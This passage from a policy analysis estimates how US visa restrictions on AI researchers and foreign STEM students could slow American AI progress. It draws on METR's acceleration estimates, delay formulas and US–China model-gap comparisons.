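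The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Claude's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

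METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind the main conclusions from the published version, so outsiders can't check it. The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

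Tadepalli thinks METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause, but Anthropic may have bought more computing for experiments to keep its faster researchers busy. With elasticities of 0.55 for research labor and 0.45 for research computing, doubling labor alone would raise the pace of progress by 46%, while doubling both would double it. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This estimate depends on how much research computing Anthropic added, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives.

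Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from METR's findings and concludes that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. By their calculation, that would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive, partly because new ideas get harder to find. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although they think it has been rising.

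### Whether automation makes people matter less

If AI does the same work as people, total research labor is

L = H + M

where *H* is the work people do and *M* is the work AI does, measured in human terms. Suppose AI does three-quarters of the total. Losing 10% of the people then reduces labor by 2.5% and, with a labor elasticity of 0.5, research output by about 1.3%. But AI may instead multiply what each person can do:

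L = m × H

Now losing 10% of the researchers reduces labor by 10% and output by 5%, whether *m* is 2 or 200. AI makes the laboratory far more productive, but the proportional loss from having fewer researchers stays the same.

For now, AI seems to multiply researchers' work more than replace it. According to the website Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. At Anthropic, people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust.

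How much AI progress depends on researchers could change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, with the share that only people can do shrinking as AI improves. While some of those tasks remain, the speed at which people do them can limit the pace of all the other research. Automation may therefore make researchers with good judgment more valuable while it makes programmers easier to replace, and many H-1B workers are programmers.

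### How fast methods spread

A country can have the best researchers and still not lead for long if its rivals quickly learn what those researchers discover. For example, OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own in January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 and the strongest version of o1 scored 2.28, a gap of little more than a month at the usual rate of progress.

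The top ten models in that study were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. More recent scores also suggest a small gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's version of the index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, 机器之心 reports. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose 4.7 points between June and August, and at that rate a three-point gap is a little over a month of progress. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

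Similar scores don't prove that one company copied another. Two laboratories can have the same idea independently, or one can make up for weaker methods with more computing. Comparing only released models also leaves out part of any lead. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. OpenAI also had an unreleased model, but there is no comparable score for it.

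Companies are trying to slow the spread of their methods. Anthropic told METR that it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it thinks its rivals don't yet know some of its methods. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, although it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Secrecy works less well when employees leave, because they take what they know with them. A visa rule that sends a researcher from San Francisco to Toronto or Beijing could therefore both reduce an American laboratory's staff and help a competitor catch up.

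If rivals learn every new method within four months, a laboratory with better researchers can never be more than four months ahead in methods. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, a four-month lead is worth about 1.8 times the computing power (6^(1/3)), so a rival with 1.8 times as much computing power could match the laboratory's models. Because rivals can copy methods but not data centers, researchers may be essential to progress in AI while computing power largely determines who leads.

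Faster progress would make the same delay a bigger disadvantage. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would improve 36-fold a year, and a rival four months behind would need 3.3 times the computing to catch up. The leader could also use its better models to do more research before anyone else had them. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has argued that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A few exceptional researchers could then matter a great deal even if their ideas spread within months, provided their laboratory was ahead when the acceleration began.

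## What the estimates imply for forecasts of AI leadership

Refusing visas slows American AI research only if laboratories end up with fewer researchers than they would otherwise have had, and only to the extent that their progress depends on researchers. A forecast therefore has to estimate four things: how many visas are lost, how many researchers are lost after employers find replacements or hire abroad, how much research is lost as a result, and how much any American lead shrinks. The evidence for each is thin, but rough estimates can at least show whether the lead is likely to shrink by days, months or years.

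### From visas lost to months lost

If the United States lost 1,000 AI workers a year for five years and nobody replaced them, it would be short 5,000 workers by the end. A loss of 1,000 a year is a severe assumption, because the Economic Innovation Group counted only 1,043 AI workers among all the H-1B approvals of fiscal 2024. Estimates of the American AI workforce vary widely, so this calculation uses a range of 50,000 to 200,000. The shortage at the end of year five would be 10% of the smaller workforce or 2.5% of the larger. Because the shortage grows steadily from zero, its average over the five years would be half as large, 5% or 1.25%.

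With a labor elasticity of 0.5, a 5% shortage lowers research output by about 2.5%, and a 1.25% shortage lowers it by about 0.6%. Over 60 months, progress in algorithms slips by 1.5 months in the smaller workforce and 0.4 months in the larger one. As a formula,

delay in months = 12 × a × q × V × (1 − r) × T² ÷ (2N)

Here *V* is the number of workers lost each year, *r* the share of them whom employers replace, *T* the number of years and *N* the size of the workforce. The productivity of a lost worker relative to the average AI worker is *q*, and *a* is the labor elasticity. The table changes one assumption at a time.

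| Assumption | Delay, workforce of 200,000 | Delay, workforce of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 months | 1.5 months |
| Employers replace every lost worker | None | None |
| American companies hire 42 people abroad for every 100 lost | 0.2 months | 0.9 months |
| Each lost worker counts as three | 1.1 months | 4.5 months |
| Labor elasticity of 0.19 | 0.1 months | 0.6 months |
| AI does three-quarters of the research labor | 0.1 months | 0.4 months |
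| Losses continue for ten years | 1.5 months | 6 months |

The third row uses Glennon's offshoring estimate and describes American companies, not research done in the United States. The figure in the last row is probably too high, because many of the workers lost in the early years would have left the country anyway within the ten years.

The 1.5-month delay in algorithms would delay AI models by less, because models also improve through increased computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, gives central estimates that capability grows by 0.55 units a year and that algorithms account for about 0.3 of those units. On these estimates, the delay in capability would be about 0.8 months. It would be shorter if computing matters more than the paper estimates. The American lead would shrink by the full delay only if rivals kept up their own pace, and rivals that copy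 American methods would have fewer new ones to copy.

### The assumptions that matter most

Replacement matters most because it can eliminate the delay. Lottery studies measure it only within a firm, so they would count an engineer hired away from a competitor as a replacement, even though the country is still one engineer short. Crowd-out among small employers in the mid-2000s is also a poor guide to how quickly a laboratory can find someone who can train a very large model.

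Tripling the assumed productivity of the lost workers triples the estimated delay, and anyone who thinks a few people produce most of the important ideas would multiply it by far more than three. AI workers make up about 1% of visa workers, so we can learn almost nothing about them from the average effect of a lottery win. We also can't estimate the labor elasticity from lottery data, because that requires records of each laboratory's researchers, computing and results.

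The size of the workforce depends on how it is defined, and the count of lost workers has to use the same definition. If only 5,000 people in the country worked on frontier methods, and the country lost 100 such workers each year, the shortage in year five would again be 10%. Dividing a broad count of lost workers by a narrow count of researchers would make the shortage look much larger than it is.

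A stricter visa rule may not reduce the number of AI workers, because as long as the cap fills, the rule mostly changes who gets the visas. In the Economic Innovation Group's simulation, ranking candidates by wage would bring in about 2,300 more AI workers a year. By the same arithmetic, that would speed up algorithmic progress by 0.9 to 3.4 months over five years.

### Large laboratories and start-ups

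The proposed fee of $103,265 per petition would be a heavier burden for a small start-up than for a large AI company. If all 59 of Anthropic's labor condition applications from early 2026 had led to petitions subject to the fee, the company would have owed about $6 million, a small expense for a developer of frontier models. A start-up with eight employees and a payroll of $1 million would pay about a tenth of that payroll to hire one worker.

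A large laboratory also has other ways to get the work done. If one with 1,000 researchers is refused ten visas and hires four of the ten people in Toronto, it is short of six researchers, or 0.6%. At an elasticity of 0.5, it loses about one day of progress a year, and it may be able to fill the other six positions by hiring from competitors. If a start-up with two researchers can't hire the third it wants and doesn't find someone else, its research output is 18% lower than it would be with three (1 − √(2 ÷ 3)), a loss of more than two months of progress a year.

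The estimate by Dimmock and colleagues implies that if 100 AI start-ups each lost one candidate in a visa lottery, about 11 fewer would raise money over the next three years, with a range of 3 to 19. The start-ups they studied entered lotteries between 2007 and 2014 and came from many industries, so the number for AI companies could be quite different.

Osmonbekov reports that the Department of Homeland Security's rule would cost employers $74.9 billion over ten years. That equals 85,000 fees a year with future payments discounted by 3% a year, so the department appears to assume that the cap will be filled every year. The immigration lawyer Elizabeth Ricci points out that this is hard to reconcile with the department's argument that the fee will persuade employers to hire Americans.

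If the cap does fill, the national total of AI researchers might barely change, or even rise, while new companies find it harder to hire. For most start-ups this wouldn't affect the frontier, because they were never going to train a frontier model, but occasionally it would matter a great deal. Moonshot AI, whose founder has an American doctorate, came close to the best American model with Kimi K3 only three years after it started. Forecasters who multiply averages can't tell whether a visa rule will turn away the next such founder.

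### The gap between US and Chinese models

American models have a clear lead in the newest scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon score 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a December 6 commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur.

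In July the United States and China had looked almost level. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten Fable 5 in a front-end coding test, and that its release had undercut American officials' comfort in a supposed lead of six to 12 months.

A change in the tests explains much of the difference between July and December. In late October, Artificial Analysis added tasks in harder reasoning, real software engineering and scientific research, and more questions that it keeps private. 祁 notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. New American releases also widened the gap.

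The measured gap between Chinese and American AI models depends heavily on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, compares a Chinese model released in June with several American ones. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test that requires rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Nearly all the models do well on easy or familiar tests, so their scores on those tests look alike.

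A gap of a few percent between AI models can correspond to a lag of many months. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) puts the American lead at 2.7% in March, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, puts it at around 3% in October. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about 6% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April, had scored 144.9, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind in reaching about the same score.

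Time is the more useful measure for a forecast. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, and in July it found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a GPT-5.2 model released six months earlier. For the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) of early 2026, Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag of four months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

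| Estimate | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

A reasonable estimate of the lead in late 2026 is six to nine months, although most of these comparisons predate Kimi K3.1 Pro and the American models released in the autumn. In the starting case, five years without the 1,000 workers would shorten that lead by 0.4 to 1.5 months. If each worker counted as three and the workforce were small, the delay would be 4.5 months, or at least half the lead.

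Other causes can change the gap between American and Chinese models faster. McGuire, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, argues that export controls on advanced chips are holding Chinese companies back, and notes that DeepSeek itself compared V4 to American models about half a year old. 祁 also stresses distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies have not confirmed all the details, and nobody outside them knows how much their models gained. If American laboratories can block distillation, the gap could widen by months within a year or two, whatever happens to visas.

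### Where the missing researchers go

China gains if American research slows, and it gains more if some of the missing researchers move there. If a fifth of the 5,000 did so, a share chosen only for illustration, they would add about 2% to the 51,000 active AI researchers whom Digital Science counts in China by the end of the five years. The average addition over the period would be 1%, which would move Chinese research forward by about 0.3 months. The actual share may well be lower, because when relations between the two countries worsened after 2016, the Chinese students whom American universities lost tended to go to other English-speaking countries.

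Canada could gain more in proportion to its size. Brinatti and Guo found about one extra application to Canada for every four lost H-1B approvals. At that rate, Canada would receive 1,250 extra applications over the five years. If all of them led to a move and Canada started with 10,000 AI workers (another invented figure), its AI workforce would be 12.5% larger by the end. By the same arithmetic, Canadian research would advance by almost two months.

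That wouldn't make Canada a leader in AI. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, and two extra months of research can't replace the computing power that such models need.

### A projection for international students

Most foreign AI researchers at American companies came first as students, so a fall in student numbers could matter more than the H-1B lottery. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026), in *Brain Freeze*, project that losing a third of foreign graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) would cost the American economy $240 billion to $481 billion a year after a decade. They get there in five steps:

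1. New restrictions on students and graduates cut the number of foreign STEM graduates who enter the American workforce by a third, every year.
2. Foreign-born workers with American degrees make up 18.7% of the 7.8 million skilled STEM workers, so losing a third of them shrinks that workforce by 6.2%.
3. Skilled STEM workers are 4.7% of the labor force, so the loss equals 0.29% of the labor force.
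4. Each percentage point of the labor force made up of foreign STEM workers adds 0.27 to 0.54 points to annual productivity growth. The loss therefore lowers growth by 0.08 to 0.16 points a year.
5. After ten years, the economy is 0.79% to 1.57% smaller, and total output is $30.4 trillion.

The first step is an assumption, which two surveys from 2025 make plausible. Among 611 prospective students abroad, the reported likelihood of enrolling in America fell from 67% to 48% if the government ended the Optional Practical Training work permit. The paper calls this a drop of 29 percentage points, but it is 19 points, or 28% of the original figure. People may not act as they say they will in a survey, especially one distributed by recruitment platforms and scientific societies. Clemens and colleagues also calculate that ending the work permit alone could produce a loss of about a third, even if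 just as many students came.

The estimates assume that nobody takes the missing graduates' place. The evidence comes from the years after 2008, when the government extended the permit and the number of STEM graduates using it rose sixfold. H-1B workers kept arriving from abroad at about the same rate, so the graduates don't seem to have pushed them out. But employers' demand was also changing in those years, and the paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect.

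The paper also reviews research on whether foreign students displace Americans. It finds no displacement nationally, but several studies find some at the most selective universities, where places are limited. Clemens and colleagues reasonably set this aside for the workforce as a whole, but it may matter for AI because leading laboratories recruit heavily from a few selective doctoral programs. If foreign students stopped coming, those programs could admit other applicants, though perhaps weaker ones.

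The step from workers to growth is the weakest part of the calculation. The 6.2% figure describes a workforce that has gone without a third of its foreign graduates for about twenty years, yet the calculation applies it in full from the first year. If the shortage grew steadily and reached 6.2% after ten years, the average shortage over the decade would be half as large, which would halve the cost to between $120 billion and $240 billion a year. If it took twenty years to reach 6.2%, the cost after ten would be $60 billion to $120 billion a year. The cost is probably somewhere between these two estimates, because many graduates leave after a few years, so the shortage would grow fastest at the start.

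The growth estimate in that step comes from a comparison of American cities by Peri, Shih and Sparber, separate from their study of the lotteries. It implies that foreign STEM workers account for 30% to 50% of American productivity growth between 1990 and 2010. That share is hard to believe, and the comparison has the usual weaknesses of shift-share designs.

*Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice 2025), the earlier version, describes the result as an informative scenario, not a prediction. Its introduction puts the cost at $220 billion to $439 billion, but its abstract already gives the higher range. The difference matches a change in the size of the economy used in the last step of the calculation, from about $28 trillion to $30.4 trillion.

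In a second scenario, only a tenth of the graduates are lost, and the cost is $72 billion to $145 billion. Clemens and colleagues offer this as a guide to what might happen if the only change were to end students' open-ended permission to stay, or to favor senior workers in the H-1B lottery. They expected the new weighted lottery to give students about 7% fewer capped visas, assuming the pool of applicants stayed the same. In the first weighted draw, the share of winners with advanced American degrees rose, mainly because the pool changed.

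The projection covers the whole economy, but one of its intermediate results can be applied to AI. Losing a third of foreign graduates would eventually reduce the number of STEM workers with doctorates by 11.5%. If the number of AI researchers fell by the same share, and the elasticity of research output with respect to that number were 0.5, output would be about 6% lower, a loss of roughly three weeks of progress every year. The effect would appear slowly, and if the shortage took twenty years to build, the total delay over the first five years would be only about 0.4 months.

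### Immigration in AI forecasts

The formulas that Whitfill and Wu and Tadepalli use for AI research have terms for labor and computing but none for immigration, so a visa rule can affect their results only by changing the amount of labor. A forecast built on such a formula can still account for immigration. If a forecaster projects a laboratory's headcount from its past growth, the projection already reflects the visa rules of those years and needs correcting only when the rules change.

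The correction for visa losses would usually be small compared with the uncertainty about computing. If the elasticities for labor and computing are equal, a laboratory could offset a 10% loss of researchers with 11% more computing for experiments (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Misjudging the growth of computing by that much would therefore cause as large an error as overlooking the worst visa losses in the starting case. This holds only while computing can substitute for people and researchers are roughly interchangeable. If either condition fails, forecasters would need to estimate how many of the few people who matter most will still be able to work in the United States, which can't be determined from headcounts.
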